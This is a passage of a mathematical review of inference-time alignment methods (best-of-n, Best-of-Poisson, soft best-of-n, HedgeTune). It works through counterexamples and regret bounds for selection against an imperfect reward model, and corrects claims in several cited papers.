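Best-of-Poisson draws k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, independently of the prompt and the answers, and then runs best-of-n with n = k+1. Its output is a mixture of best-of-n policies. If g(n) is the expected true reward of best-of-n, then the expected true reward of Best-of-Poisson is the average of g(k+1) over the Poisson distribution. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so no μ gives a higher expected true reward than the best fixed n. When μ is above zero, every pool size has positive probability, so Best-of-Poisson matches the best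 fixed n only if g(n) is the same for every n.

This result needs no assumption about ranks, ties or the shape of the true reward, and it holds for one prompt or an average over many. Khalaf and colleagues do not state it, but it follows directly from their definition.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an answer's true reward equals its proxy rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to a rank of 0.9 and is zero above that. A single draw then has an expected true reward of 0.405. The best fixed pool size is three, which gives 0.492. Best-of-Poisson does best when μ is about 1.9, which gives 0.466, a loss of 0.026. At that setting the pool contains a single answer 15% of the time, which is too little selection, and six or more answers 4% of the time, which is too much.

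The tilted policy does slightly worse still, peaking at 0.460 with β near 2.65. Best-of-Poisson cannot do better than best-of-3 because its exact version is a mixture of best-of-n policies. On uniform ranks, the tilted policy is also such a mixture, so the same limit applies. The tilted policy minimizes KL divergence for a given proxy reward, which does not necessarily maximize true reward. The argument does not cover soft best-of-n with a finite pool, which sometimes returns an answer other than the top-scoring one.

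Even when the location of g's peak is uncertain, a random pool size does no better on average than the best fixed n, because some fixed n maximizes the average of g over the possibilities. Randomizing can still protect against the worst case by spreading the risk, since any one fixed n may turn out to be a particularly bad choice.

Best-of-Poisson is more useful when the KL divergence itself matters. A developer may want to keep the distribution of answers within, say, 0.1 nats of a model that has passed safety tests, or to estimate what training against a reward model with a KL penalty would produce. In principle, such training aims at the tilted policy, and each new penalty requires another run. Changing μ in Best-of-Poisson can approximate the result, provided that the reward is the proxy rank.

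### A variable cost per prompt

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that best-of-n slows generation by a factor of n. Best-of-Poisson slows it by a factor of μ + 1 on average, but the factor varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of √μ. At μ = 4, about 2% of prompts get one answer and about 5% get nine or more.

Over many prompts, the variation in the number of answers nearly averages out. A thousand prompts at μ = 4 need 5,000 answers on average, with a standard deviation of 63, or 1.3%. The randomness therefore hardly affects the total samples drawn, which *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses to measure efficiency. It matters more to a single user, because some users wait several times as long as others if the program generates answers one after another. If it generates them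 in parallel, the hardware needs room for occasional large pools.

*ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) estimates the distribution of rewards for each prompt, then uses the estimate to decide how many answers to draw. This directs computation to the prompts where more draws are likely to help, whereas Best-of-Poisson chooses the pool size at random, regardless of how hard the prompt is. Choosing the pool size for each prompt can also do better than the best fixed n, because performance can peak at a different n for different prompts.

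### Ties and raw scores

The formulas for the density, mean and KL divergence hold only if no two answers tie. Ties are common when a reward model gives coarse grades or when the language model often repeats itself. For these cases, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives a formula for best-of-n from earlier work. Let F be the probability that a draw scores no higher than a given value, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner then has that score with probability F^n − (F⁻)^n. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives the corresponding formula for Best-of-Poisson:

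F × exp(μ(F−1)) − F⁻ × exp(μ(F⁻−1))

Suppose a checker gives half of a model's answers a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, and breaks ties at random. At μ = 4, Best-of-Poisson returns an answer scoring 1 with probability 0.932, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.446 nats. The formula for uniform ranks overstates this divergence, giving 0.674, because it is for answers with distinct ranks, while selection here only shifts probability from one group to the other. With only two possible scores, both Best-of-Poisson and best-of-n produce exactly a tilted policy, so Best-of-Poisson is no more efficient than best-of-n.

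Using raw scores instead of ranks as the reward changes the comparison more. Like best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson uses only the order of the scores, whereas the tilted policy depends on the gaps between them. If raw scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation one, Best-of-Poisson with μ = 4 returns an average score of 1.095 at the same KL divergence of 0.674 nats. A policy tilted by the raw scores reaches that average with 0.600 nats. The excess of 0.074 nats is more than a hundred times the excess on ranks and ten times the looser of the two published ceilings. The claim of near-optimality therefore depends on measuring reward by rank, where a move from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts as much as one from the 89th to the 99th.

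The ranks must also be specific to each prompt. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves* distinguishes tilting within each prompt from tilting a pool of answers to many prompts. The two agree only if the tilted policy's normalizing constant, Z, is the same for every prompt. Z usually varies across prompts when tilting uses raw scores, and pooled tilting then gives more weight to prompts whose answers score highly. Uniform ranks make Z equal to (exp(β) − 1)/β on every prompt, so the two agree.

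Best-of-Poisson makes this calibration automatically because it compares only answers to the same prompt and uses only their order. With an average of five answers, it can approximate the policy tilted by ranks without estimating the ranks, whereas soft best-of-n must estimate them before it can weight answers by rank. Choosing μ is a separate problem that requires some measurements of true reward.

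## HedgeTune and the search for the peak of true reward

Best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson leave the user to choose how strongly to select. HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced alongside Best-of-Poisson, uses a stored set of answers with both proxy and true rewards to estimate the setting at which expected true reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues justify the search with a theorem that expected true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The theorem is false as worded in June 2025, but adding a condition on the shape of the true reward makes it true.

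### The one-extremum theorem

Let θ stand for the setting, and let p_θ(u) be the density of the returned answer's proxy rank. If r(u) is the average true reward of answers with rank u, expected true reward is

f(θ) = ∫ r(u) × p_θ(u) du

The theorem places two conditions on the selection method:

1. Take any two settings and divide the density at the higher one by the density at the lower one. The ratio must strictly increase with u. Statisticians call this a strict monotone likelihood ratio, and the paper uses an equivalent term, strict total positivity of order 2.
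2. The derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ must be continuous and strictly increasing in u. Statisticians call this derivative the score function and write it ψ(u, θ). It has nothing to do with the scores that a reward model gives.

Under both conditions, turning up the setting moves probability towards higher ranks, and the second condition implies the first. Best-of-n meets both because the ratio of its densities for pool sizes n > m is (n/m) × u^(n−m), and its score function is 1/n + log u. Best-of-Poisson and the tilted policy also meet both.

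The theorem concludes that f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. That leaves four patterns:

- **Steady gain:** expected true reward rises at every setting.
- **Rise then fall:** it peaks and then declines, which the paper calls reward hacking.
- **Fall then rise:** it declines at first and recovers under stronger selection. The paper calls this reward grokking.
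- **Immediate loss:** any selection makes the answers worse.

Plotting the curve against KL divergence instead of θ does not change the pattern, since KL divergence increases with the setting.

Khalaf and colleagues call this result "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", and the abstract of the published version still describes a rise followed by a fall as an inevitable property of a broad class of methods. The theorem is much weaker than that. Steady gain is one of its four patterns, and it occurs whenever better-scored answers are better on average, as with the normally distributed errors that Gao and colleagues analysed. If the theorem is true, it shows that a curve that has risen and fallen never rises again, but not that the curve must fall. Whether it falls depends on the quality of the answers the reward model ranks highest, and the theorem includes no assumption about that.

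### Predicting the pattern

Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for predicting which pattern will occur. Under this rule, the slope of r at rank 0 determines whether expected true reward rises or falls at first, and the slope at rank 1 determines how it ends. The claim about rank 1 is right for best-of-n with large pools when that slope is not zero, because the answer selected from a large pool is near the top. The claim about rank 0 is wrong, because even a single draw can come from any rank.

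For example, let r rise linearly from 0 at rank 0 to 0.2 at rank 0.2, then fall linearly to 0 at rank 1. Expected true reward is 0.10 for a single draw and 0.08 for best-of-2, and it keeps falling as n grows. The rule wrongly predicts a rise and then a fall, because the slope of r is positive at the bottom and negative at the top.

A correct test for the start of the curve is also simple, though the paper does not include it. The density of the winner's rank is 1 for a single draw and 2u for best-of-2, so the difference in expected true reward is

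f(2) − f(1) = ∫ r(u) × (2u − 1) du

The difference in average true reward between best-of-2 and a single draw is twice the covariance between true reward and proxy rank among ordinary answers. (Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and it is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.) Best-of-2 therefore beats a single draw exactly when this covariance is positive. Its sign also determines whether a small β or a small μ helps.

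### A curve that turns twice

The June 2025 theorem covers "any bounded, non-negative true reward". Non-negativity restricts little, since adding a constant to every true reward raises the whole curve without changing its shape. Boundedness is also a weak condition, because graders use finite scales. Together, these conditions allow r to have almost any shape, and a short calculation, not taken from the paper, shows that they are too weak.

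Suppose that the true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9, 1 again for ranks above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The chance that best-of-n returns an answer with true reward 1 is

0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n

| n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.401 |
| 3 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 0.598 |
| 10 | 0.358 |
| 50 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 |

Expected true reward rises until n = 3, falls to its lowest value at n = 45, and then climbs towards 1. The curve has two turning points, although best-of-n meets both conditions on the method and the true reward is bounded and non-negative.

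The proof misapplies a theorem by Samuel Karlin. The theorem concerns a fixed function of u that changes sign once. If the densities meet the first condition above, the average of this function under p_θ changes sign at most once as θ varies. Khalaf and colleagues want to show that the slope of f changes sign at most once. The slope is the average of r(u) × ψ(u, θ), which changes sign only once in u. But this function changes with θ, so Karlin's theorem does not apply.

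The argument, if valid, would also rule out the pattern the paper was meant to explain, in which f rises and then falls. Karlin's theorem preserves the order of the signs, and r × ψ goes from negative to positive as u increases, so the slope of f could only go from negative to positive.

Khalaf and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025. Their conference slides give an informal version of the theorem, in which expected true reward has at most one extremum if the method is "greedy", meaning that a higher setting makes it more likely to choose answers with higher proxy reward. This version puts no condition on the true reward. The example above contradicts any version that restricts only the method, since best-of-n satisfies every such restriction. A version that also restricts the shape of r could be correct.

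In practice the second turn may be hard to notice. The reward model in the example overrates answers between the 90th percentile and the top 0.1%, but scores the top 0.1% correctly. A developer who tested pools of up to 50 answers would see one rise and one fall and would choose n = 3, and no other pool size below 934 does better.

### A condition that guarantees a single peak

For best-of-n, a single peak follows if r itself changes direction only once, rising with rank up to some rank a and falling after it. The proof is short. Integration by parts gives the slope of expected true reward as

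f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) × log(1/u) × u^n du

Multiplying the integral by the positive factor a^(−n) turns u^n into (u/a)^n without changing the integral's sign. Below rank a, r′ is positive and (u/a)^n shrinks as n grows. Above rank a, r′ is negative and (u/a)^n grows. Both changes lower the integral, so it can cross zero only once, from positive to negative. Expected true reward therefore has at most one peak and no trough. If r instead falls and then rises, the same argument with the signs reversed gives at most one trough.

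The same argument works for Best-of-Poisson, with u(1−u) × exp(μ(u−1)) in place of log(1/u) × u^n. For the tilted policy, the result follows from applying Karlin's theorem to r minus a constant, a function that does not depend on θ. This requires a version of the theorem for functions that change sign twice, and the tilted policy's densities meet that version's stronger conditions.

When many prompts share one setting, the condition applies to r averaged over those prompts. This average can change direction several times even if r changes direction only once on each prompt. Suppose half of the prompts have true reward 1 only between ranks 0.5 and 0.9, and the other half only above rank 0.999. Each kind of prompt satisfies the condition on its own, but their average is half the true reward in the example above, so the combined curve again turns twice.

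A developer with enough labelled answers can check the condition by sorting the answers by proxy rank and plotting the average true reward in each band of ranks. The plot is least informative at the very top, where there are few answers, but selection from a large pool draws on these top-ranked answers.

### HedgeTune step by step

HedgeTune finds the setting where the slope of f is zero. Khalaf and colleagues present it as a short algorithm, with the following steps for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson:

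HedgeTune takes as input M answers from the reference policy, each with both a proxy reward and a true reward. It does not need the language model's probabilities, so it also works with models available only through an API. The developer runs it once, before deployment, and would need to rerun it after changing the language model, the reward model or the kind of prompt.

HedgeTune converts proxy rewards to ranks by sorting the M answers from lowest to highest reward and giving the i-th answer the rank i/M. With several prompts, it must rank each prompt's answers separately. True rewards keep their original scale.

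**Look up the density and the score function.** These depend on the method:

| Method | Density of the returned rank | Score function ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n × u^(n−1) | 1/n + log u |
| Best-of-Poisson | (1 + μu) × exp(μ(u−1)) | u − 1 + u/(1 + μu) |
| Tilted policy | β × exp(βu)/(exp(β) − 1) | u minus the mean returned rank |

The score function is positive at ranks that become more likely as the setting rises and negative at ranks that become less likely. For best-of-n, the sign changes at rank exp(−1/n), which is 0.717 at n = 3 and 0.990 at n = 100. Increasing n slightly from 100 therefore moves probability from the lower 99% of answers to the top 1%. The table includes the tilted policy for comparison because soft best-of-n approaches it in large pools.

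**Compute the slope.** HedgeTune estimates the slope of expected true reward with the sum

R(θ) = Σ r_i × ψ(u_i, θ) × p_θ(u_i) × (1/M)

Each term is an answer's true reward times the rate at which its probability of being returned changes with the setting. At the peak setting, the terms sum to zero.

A standard root-finding method then finds the θ for which R(θ) = 0. Bisection, for example, starts from one value of θ where R is positive and another where it is negative, evaluates R halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the sign changes. A few dozen repetitions give more precision than the data support.

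**Round.** For best-of-n the root is usually not a whole number, so HedgeTune takes the nearest integer. Best-of-Poisson needs no rounding.

Khalaf and colleagues test HedgeTune on an invented true reward proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5. Pools of 12 and 13 answers give the same expected reward, 0.679, compared with 0.187 for a single draw. Khalaf and colleagues report that HedgeTune finds the correct peak for both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson.

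### Weak points in the search

A root of R can be a trough instead of a peak. In the example whose curve turns twice, R is zero near n = 3 and again near n = 45, where expected true reward is lowest. A search between n = 10 and n = 1,000 would find the second root. If R never changes sign, there is no root, and the best setting is at one end of the range tested.

The sum is also accurate only when M is much larger than n, because it treats the density as constant between neighbouring ranks, and for large n the density rises steeply at the top. With 100 stored answers and n = 100, the factors p_θ(u_i) × (1/M) add up to 1.58 instead of 1, and the top answer's factor is 1.00 instead of 0.63. The paper's own data include 12,600 answers per prompt, so this is not a concern there, but a developer with a hundred labelled answers to a prompt could get a badly wrong root.

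For best-of-n, a direct calculation avoids both problems. If n draws come with replacement from the M stored answers, the i-th lowest-scoring answer wins with probability (i/M)^n − ((i−1)/M)^n. Multiplying each answer's true reward by its probability of winning and adding the results gives f(n). A computer can do this for every n from 1 to 1,000 almost instantly, so the developer can see the whole curve and pick the n with the highest value. This also avoids rounding the root to a whole number, which can pick the wrong neighbour. For example, if the true reward is u − u^2.1, the root is 1.45, which rounds to 1, although n = 2 does slightly better. Most of the effort in tuning goes into obtaining the true rewards, and root-finding doesn't reduce it.

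### The slope for soft best-of-n

For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune fixes n and searches over β. No simple formula exists for the density of the returned rank, but the slope can be worked out one pool at a time. In a pool with ranks u_1 to u_n, soft best-of-n returns answer i with probability p_i, proportional to exp(β × u_i). Let ū be the average rank in the pool, weighted by these probabilities. As β rises, p_i changes at the rate p_i × (u_i − ū), so the pool's expected true reward changes at the rate

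Σ p_i × r(u_i) × (u_i − ū)

This is the covariance between true reward and rank within the pool. The slope of f is the average of this covariance over all possible pools.

Khalaf and colleagues derive this result in their appendix, but the condition in their main text sets the covariance between true reward and rank across all returned answers to zero. That covariance is the sum of the average covariance within pools and the covariance between the pools' average true rewards and their average ranks. Changing β cannot increase true reward through the second term, because soft best-of-n can choose only among the answers in the pool it has drawn. As n grows, pools become more alike and the second term disappears, so the main-text condition is exact only in the large-pool limit, where soft best-of-n becomes the tilted policy.

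When n = 1, there is only one sample to choose from, so β has no effect and the slope is zero everywhere. The overall covariance, however, equals that of the reference policy, which is usually not zero.

A separate calculation shows that the condition can also give a wrong answer at n = 2. Let the true reward be u − u^4. Expected true reward then rises steadily with β, from 0.300 at β = 0, where the choice is random, to 0.333 for best-of-2. However, the overall covariance is 0.017 at β = 0 and approaches −0.008 as β grows, so it must cross zero at some finite β. The condition in the main text places a peak there, even though expected true reward is still rising. Stopping at that β loses little in this example, at most 0.033 in expected true reward.

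The appendix gives a procedure that uses the correct slope. It simulates many pools of n ranks, computes the covariance within each pool, averages the results, and searches for the β that makes the average zero. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee a peak for soft best-of-n and that simple estimates of the density made the search numerically unstable. When no value of β reaches the peak, which often happens with small pools, they use the best value available.

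### A worked example

Suppose an answer at proxy rank u has true reward u − u^10. True reward then rises almost in line with proxy rank for most answers, peaks at 0.697 at rank 0.774, and falls to zero at rank 1. The reward model is therefore informative about most answers but badly overrates those it scores highest. Because true reward changes direction only once, its expected value has a single peak as the parameter of best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson or the tilted policy varies. The calculations for this example do not come from the paper.

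For best-of-n, the average of u^k is n/(n+k), so expected true reward is

f(n) = n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) = 9n/((n+1)(n+10))

HedgeTune's condition, that the average of r × ψ is zero, becomes

1/(n+1)² = 10/(n+10)²

Taking square roots gives n + 10 = √10 × (n + 1), so n = √10, or about 3.16, which rounds to 3. Best-of-3 gives 0.519 and best-of-4 gives 0.514, so rounding works here. Choosing n too large does far more harm than a small rounding error. Best-of-10 gives 0.409, exactly the same as a single draw, and best-of-100 gives 0.081.

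Best-of-Poisson peaks at 0.498 when μ is about 2.7, or 3.7 draws on average. The tilted policy peaks at 0.493 when β is near 3.7. Both are mixtures of best-of-n policies, so neither can beat best-of-3.

Soft best-of-n with a small pool is not a mixture of this kind, so it can do better than the best fixed n. At n = 3, a large but finite β slightly outperforms best-of-3. When the two highest ranks in a pool are nearly equal, the lower-ranked response has the higher true reward on average, and a large β gives that response a substantial chance of being selected only in those near-ties. This advantage disappears as the pool grows and soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy.

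The peak setting also depends on how the true reward is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* notes that expected true reward, the quantity HedgeTune maximizes, may not be meaningful in many practical settings. Suppose users in this example care only whether an answer's true reward reaches 0.65. With the same answers and reward model, the share of returned answers that pass is 32.2% at n = 3 and 32.9% at n = 4, so the best pool size is now 4.

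### The ceiling from the best top slice

A simple limit applies to how much a better selection rule could gain if it favours higher ranks, meaning that the density of the returned rank never decreases with u. Best-of-n, soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and the tilted policy all meet this condition when applied to ranks.

Any such density is a stack of horizontal layers. The bottom layer covers all ranks, and each layer above it covers only the ranks from some point t up to 1. Drawing an answer from one layer means picking at random from the top 1 − t of the model's answers, so the rule is a mixture of random picks from top slices. Its expected true reward is an average of the slices' mean true rewards, so the highest it can be is the mean true reward of the best top slice.

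When the true reward is u − u^10, the best slice is the top 42% of answers, which has a mean true reward of 0.574. No choice of n, β or μ gives a higher mean. The table compares the methods.

| Rule | Setting | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | none | 0.409 |
| Best-of-100 | untuned | 0.081 |
| Tilted policy | β = 3.7 | 0.493 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 2.7 | 0.498 |
| Best-of-3 | tuned | 0.519 |
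| Random pick from the top 42% | best slice | 0.574 |

A simple rule reaches the ceiling by drawing answers one at a time and returning the first whose rank is above 0.58, which takes 2.4 draws on average. It requires estimating the score at that rank for each prompt. A rule can exceed the ceiling only by giving some higher-ranked answers less probability than lower-ranked ones. Always returning an answer near rank 0.774 would give 0.697, but this requires knowing exactly where the reward model starts to go wrong.

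The ceiling can be estimated from labelled data in one pass through the answers, sorted from highest to lowest proxy rank. The estimate is the highest value that the running average of true reward reaches, though the average over the first few answers is too noisy to trust. If the average over all answers is the highest, no rule that favours higher ranks can beat a single draw.

### Comparing tuned with untuned methods

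In this example, soft best-of-n with n = 100 and a tuned β scores about 0.49, six times as much as best-of-100. But a pool of 100 is far too large for best-of-n, and best-of-3 scores 0.519 with 97 fewer draws. The apparent advantage of soft best-of-n therefore comes entirely from tuning one method and not the other.

Khalaf and colleagues plot the gain from soft best-of-n with the best β over best-of-n with the same n. This comparison is useful to a developer who can adjust only β and cannot change how the pool is used. Most developers can also change how many answers they select from, because a program that has already drawn 100 answers can run best-of-3 on the first three. The labels that HedgeTune uses to tune β are also enough to tune n. A fair test of a randomized method therefore compares it with best-of-n at the n that gives the highest true reward, chosen using the same labels, and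 reports the average number of draws for each method.

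## Bounds on true reward when the reward model is wrong

HedgeTune needs answers whose true rewards are known. A second line of theory needs only a summary of how large the reward model's errors are. Researchers can use this to calculate the largest loss of true reward that a selection method could cause with any reward model with errors of that size.

### Regret, coverage and tilted error

Aminian and colleagues derived bounds of this kind for soft best-of-n and best-of-n. They measure both rewards by rank. An answer's proxy reward is its proxy rank, and its true reward is the share of the reference policy's answers that are truly worse. A method's regret is the true reward of the best possible answer minus the expected true reward of the answer the method returns. The best answer has a true reward of 1, so regret lies between 0 and 1.

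Coverage is one divided by the probability that a single draw from the reference policy is a best answer. If one draw in 10,000 is a best answer, coverage is 10,000. Higher coverage is therefore worse, despite the name. The bounds use C_true, the coverage for the answers that are truly best, and C_proxy, the coverage for those that the reward model ranks highest.

Tilted error is an average of the squared difference between the two rewards:

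ε_β = (1/β) × log E[exp(β × (true reward − proxy reward)²)]

The average E is over the reference policy's answers. At β = 0 the tilted error is the ordinary mean squared error, and as β grows it approaches the largest squared error on any answer. If a reward model is wrong by 1 on 5% of answers and exact on the rest, its tilted error is 0.05 at β = 0, 0.14 at β = 2, 0.70 at β = 10 and 1 in the limit.

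These definitions are not fully consistent. If ranks are exactly uniform between 0 and 1, the top-ranked answers have zero total probability, so coverage is infinite. Coverage is finite only when the model has a limited set of answers and ranks are only roughly uniform. For long text, coverage can still be extremely large unless many answers tie for best.

### The upper bounds

For soft best-of-n, the regret is at most

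√ε_β × (√C_proxy + √C_true) + √(2 × log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + log(C_true)/β

The first term is the true reward lost to the reward model's errors. Coverage multiplies it because a reward model can be accurate on average and still be completely wrong about an answer that appears once in 10,000 draws. The second term is the loss from using a finite pool, and it shrinks to zero as n grows. The third is the loss from soft selection, since a finite β sometimes returns an answer other than the top-scoring one.

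Aminian and colleagues get the bound for best-of-n by letting β go to infinity:

√ε_∞ × (√C_proxy + √C_true) + √(2 × log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n))

The bound for best-of-n has no softness term, but its error term uses the largest squared error. If the reward model is right, the error terms are zero and best-of-n has the smaller bound, as expected, since it then returns the best answer in every pool. If the reward model is wrong, a moderate β can give the smaller bound, because it can reduce the error term by more than the softness term adds.

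The paper illustrates this with answers that are either good or bad. The reference policy produces a good answer 5% of the time, both coverage values are 20, and n is 256. If the reward model is wrong on 5% of answers, the bound for best-of-n is 9.32. The bound for soft best-of-n is lowest at β = 1.9, where it is 5.20. The paper calls such a value of β a "sweet spot".

### Why the comparison fails

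Regret cannot exceed 1, and both numbers are far above that, so neither bound rules anything out. More realistic coverage values make the bounds even looser. With both coverage values at 10,000 and a tilted error of 0.01, the error term alone is 0.1 × (100 + 100) = 20. That term falls below 1 only if the tilted error is below 0.000025.

Even if the bounds were informative, a smaller upper bound would not show that a method has less regret, and in the paper's example the method with the smaller bound has more. A C_proxy of 20 means that the reward model gives its top score to 5% of answers. If its scores are wrong for 5% of all answers, half of the top-scored answers are good. Best-of-256 almost always returns a top-scored answer, so its regret is 0.50. Soft best-of-256 at β = 1.9 returns one only about a quarter of the time, and its regret is 0.85. No value of β does better than best-of-n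 here, because the top-scored answers are better on average than the others.

The apparent advantage of a finite β comes from an unnecessary step in the proof. The proof first bounds the effect of the errors using the mean squared error, then replaces the mean squared error with the tilted error, which is never smaller. Without this replacement, the soft bound holds with the mean squared error at every β. Letting β go to infinity then gives a best-of-n bound that also uses the mean squared error. The two bounds share their first two terms, but the soft bound has an additional term, log(C_true)/β. In this sharper version, best-of-n has the smaller bound whether the reward model is right or wrong.

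| | Best-of-256 | Soft best-of-256, β = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Published bound | 9.32 | 5.20 |
| Bound with mean squared error | 2.38 | 3.96 |
| Actual regret | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Aminian and colleagues suggest, as future work, using separate inverse temperatures for the error and the selection. The sharper version does this by setting the error's inverse temperature to zero.

A second argument in the paper uses KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that true reward grows with the square root of the divergence from the reference policy, and the paper infers that more divergence is desirable. It then bounds the divergence between soft best-of-n using the true reward and soft best-of-n using the proxy. Both this bound and the bound on divergence from the reference policy rise with β, so the paper concludes that some intermediate β is best. But these are also upper bounds, and the one on divergence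 from the reference policy is loose. At n = 64 and β = 2, it is 1.9 nats, while the tilted policy's divergence is 0.15 nats.

### A bound without coverage

A more useful guarantee follows from the same inequality, applied directly to the method's output. Let K be the average, over returned answers, of the returned probability divided by the reference probability. The expected true reward is then at least the mean proxy rank minus √(K × mean squared error), so

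regret ≤ (1 − mean proxy rank) + √(K × mean squared error)

With uniform proxy ranks, K is n²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n and close to β/2 for the tilted policy when β is above about 5. If the mean squared error is 0.01, the upper bound on regret is lowest at n = 8 for best-of-n, where it is 0.318, and at β near 9 for the tilted policy, where it is 0.323. The bound rises to 0.72 for best-of-n at n = 100 and for the tilted policy at β = 100.

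This guarantee accounts for the real danger of selecting too hard. A moderate β protects against that danger, but a moderate n protects against it almost exactly as well. A finite β therefore gives a clearly better guarantee only when n is fixed at too large a value.

### The lower bounds

Aminian and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which say how much regret a method must have. For best-of-n, regret is at least

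γ × (1 − 1/C_true)^n − min(1, n × √ε_∞)

where γ is the gap in true reward between the best answers and the next best. The first part is the loss from pools that contain no best answer. The bound for soft best-of-n adds the chance of passing over a best answer that is in the pool.

In the example with good and bad answers, γ is 1. With n = 32 and a perfect reward model, the lower bound on regret is 0.19 for best-of-n and 0.30 for soft best-of-n at β = 2. If the reward model makes any errors, the best-of-n bound drops to −0.81, which is uninformative because regret is never negative. With ranks, the bound is weak even without errors. If a model has 10,000 equally likely answers with different true ranks, γ is 0.0001 and the lower bound cannot exceed γ.

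The paper plots these values with the label "Higher is Better" and interprets the low value for best-of-n as a weak guarantee against collapse. This is backwards, because a lower bound on regret is a minimum loss. A high value is therefore worse, and a negative value doesn't show whether there is any loss. The case for soft selection has to rest on experiments, including the paper's own, rather than these bounds.

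### Best-of-n judged by expected true reward

Whether a better method than best-of-n exists depends on how the answers are scored. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use expected true reward on its original scale. They assume that the reward model has a known root-mean-square error, e, on the reference policy's answers. They compare each method with a comparator policy, which need not be optimal. Coverage, C, is the comparator's probability divided by the reference probability, averaged over the comparator's answers. If the comparator returns only best answers, drawn in proportion to their reference probabilities, C equals C_true.

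They first prove a limit for every method. Whatever the method, some combination of true reward, reward model and comparator makes its regret at least √C × e/4. For best-of-n with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that regret is at most about

C/n + √n × e

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term falls with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second rises because a larger pool gives more weight to rare answers, on which the reward model may be badly wrong. If C is about 1 and e is 0.001, the two terms balance at n = 100, where each is 0.01. The limit for all methods is of order 0.001, so best-of-n falls short by a factor of about ten.

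Huang and colleagues show that this shortfall is real and does not come from a loose proof. For any sufficiently large n, there is a problem where best-of-n has regret of order √n × e, so sampling too many answers can do serious harm. For every n, there is also a problem with small coverage where its regret is at least of order e^(2/3), up to logarithms. The problem in this second result can depend on n, so whatever n someone chooses from C and e alone, some problem will produce regret this large. The theorem does not cover someone who tunes n on labelled answers to the problem at hand, as HedgeTune does.

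Best-of-n does much better if the comparator never makes any answer much more likely than the reference policy does. Huang and colleagues define uniform coverage as the largest ratio between the probabilities that the comparator and the reference policy give the same answer. When uniform coverage is at most C, a tuned best-of-n matches the limit up to a logarithmic factor. This condition holds when answers are simply right or wrong and the comparator samples from the right ones, because every right answer then becomes more likely by the same factor, so the shortfall concerns graded rewards.

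As a remedy, they propose pessimistic selection, which replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. Above a cut-off, an answer's probability then rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. They prove that this reaches √C × e, up to a constant, and that the guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

They prove no theorem about soft best-of-n with a finite pool, but they remark on its large-pool limit, the tilted policy. Citing *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), they say this policy can miss the rate √C × e at every β. In that paper's example, the reference policy gives a safe answer half the time. This answer has true reward 0.5, and the reward model scores it correctly. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2m). One has true reward 1 and proxy reward 0, and the other has true reward 0 and proxy reward 1. All other answers have true and proxy reward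 0.

With m = 100 and β = 9.2, the tilted policy returns the overrated answer as often as the safe one, and expected true reward is 0.25. A smaller β avoids this failure. At β = 4.6, the policy returns the safe answer 83% of the time, and expected true reward rises to 0.42. If β = log m, the shortfall from 0.5 and the reward model's root-mean-square error both shrink like 1/√m. This example therefore does not show that every β fails. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* relies on a more complicated construction in its appendix for that claim.

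In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) also compare soft best-of-n with the pessimistic method. They find that the soft method has the smaller regret bound when very high proxy scores are rare, and that the pessimistic method has the smaller bound when many answers score near the maximum. Like Aminian and colleagues, they compare only upper bounds. The distinction also depends on using raw scores, because converting scores to ranks gives every prompt the same share of answers near the maximum.

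### Best-of-n judged by win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Ved Sriraman and Adam Block, is more favourable to best-of-n. Block is also an author of the paper by Huang and colleagues. The new analysis scores a method by its win rate, the probability that its answer is truly better than a draw from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win.

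The choice between true reward and win rate matters most for rare, outstanding answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worth 100 and all the others are worth between 0 and 1. Replacing an answer at the 99th percentile with an outstanding one adds at least 99 to the true reward, but at most 0.01 to the win rate. Missing a few exceptional answers therefore barely lowers the win rate, and the problems that make best-of-n look bad in the earlier paper no longer count much against it.

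Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is the more natural measure when the only evidence of quality is people's choices between pairs of answers. They also measure the reward model's error by pairwise comparison. The pairwise error, p, is roughly the probability that the model picks the wrong winner between two draws from the reference policy. Multiplying all scores by ten changes the squared error but not p. They also replace average coverage with an excess, E_M, the total probability by which the comparator exceeds M times the reference policy. E_M is zero if the comparator makes no answer more than M times as likely as the reference policy does.

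Their first theorem says that the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

n × p × log(1/p) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/p)

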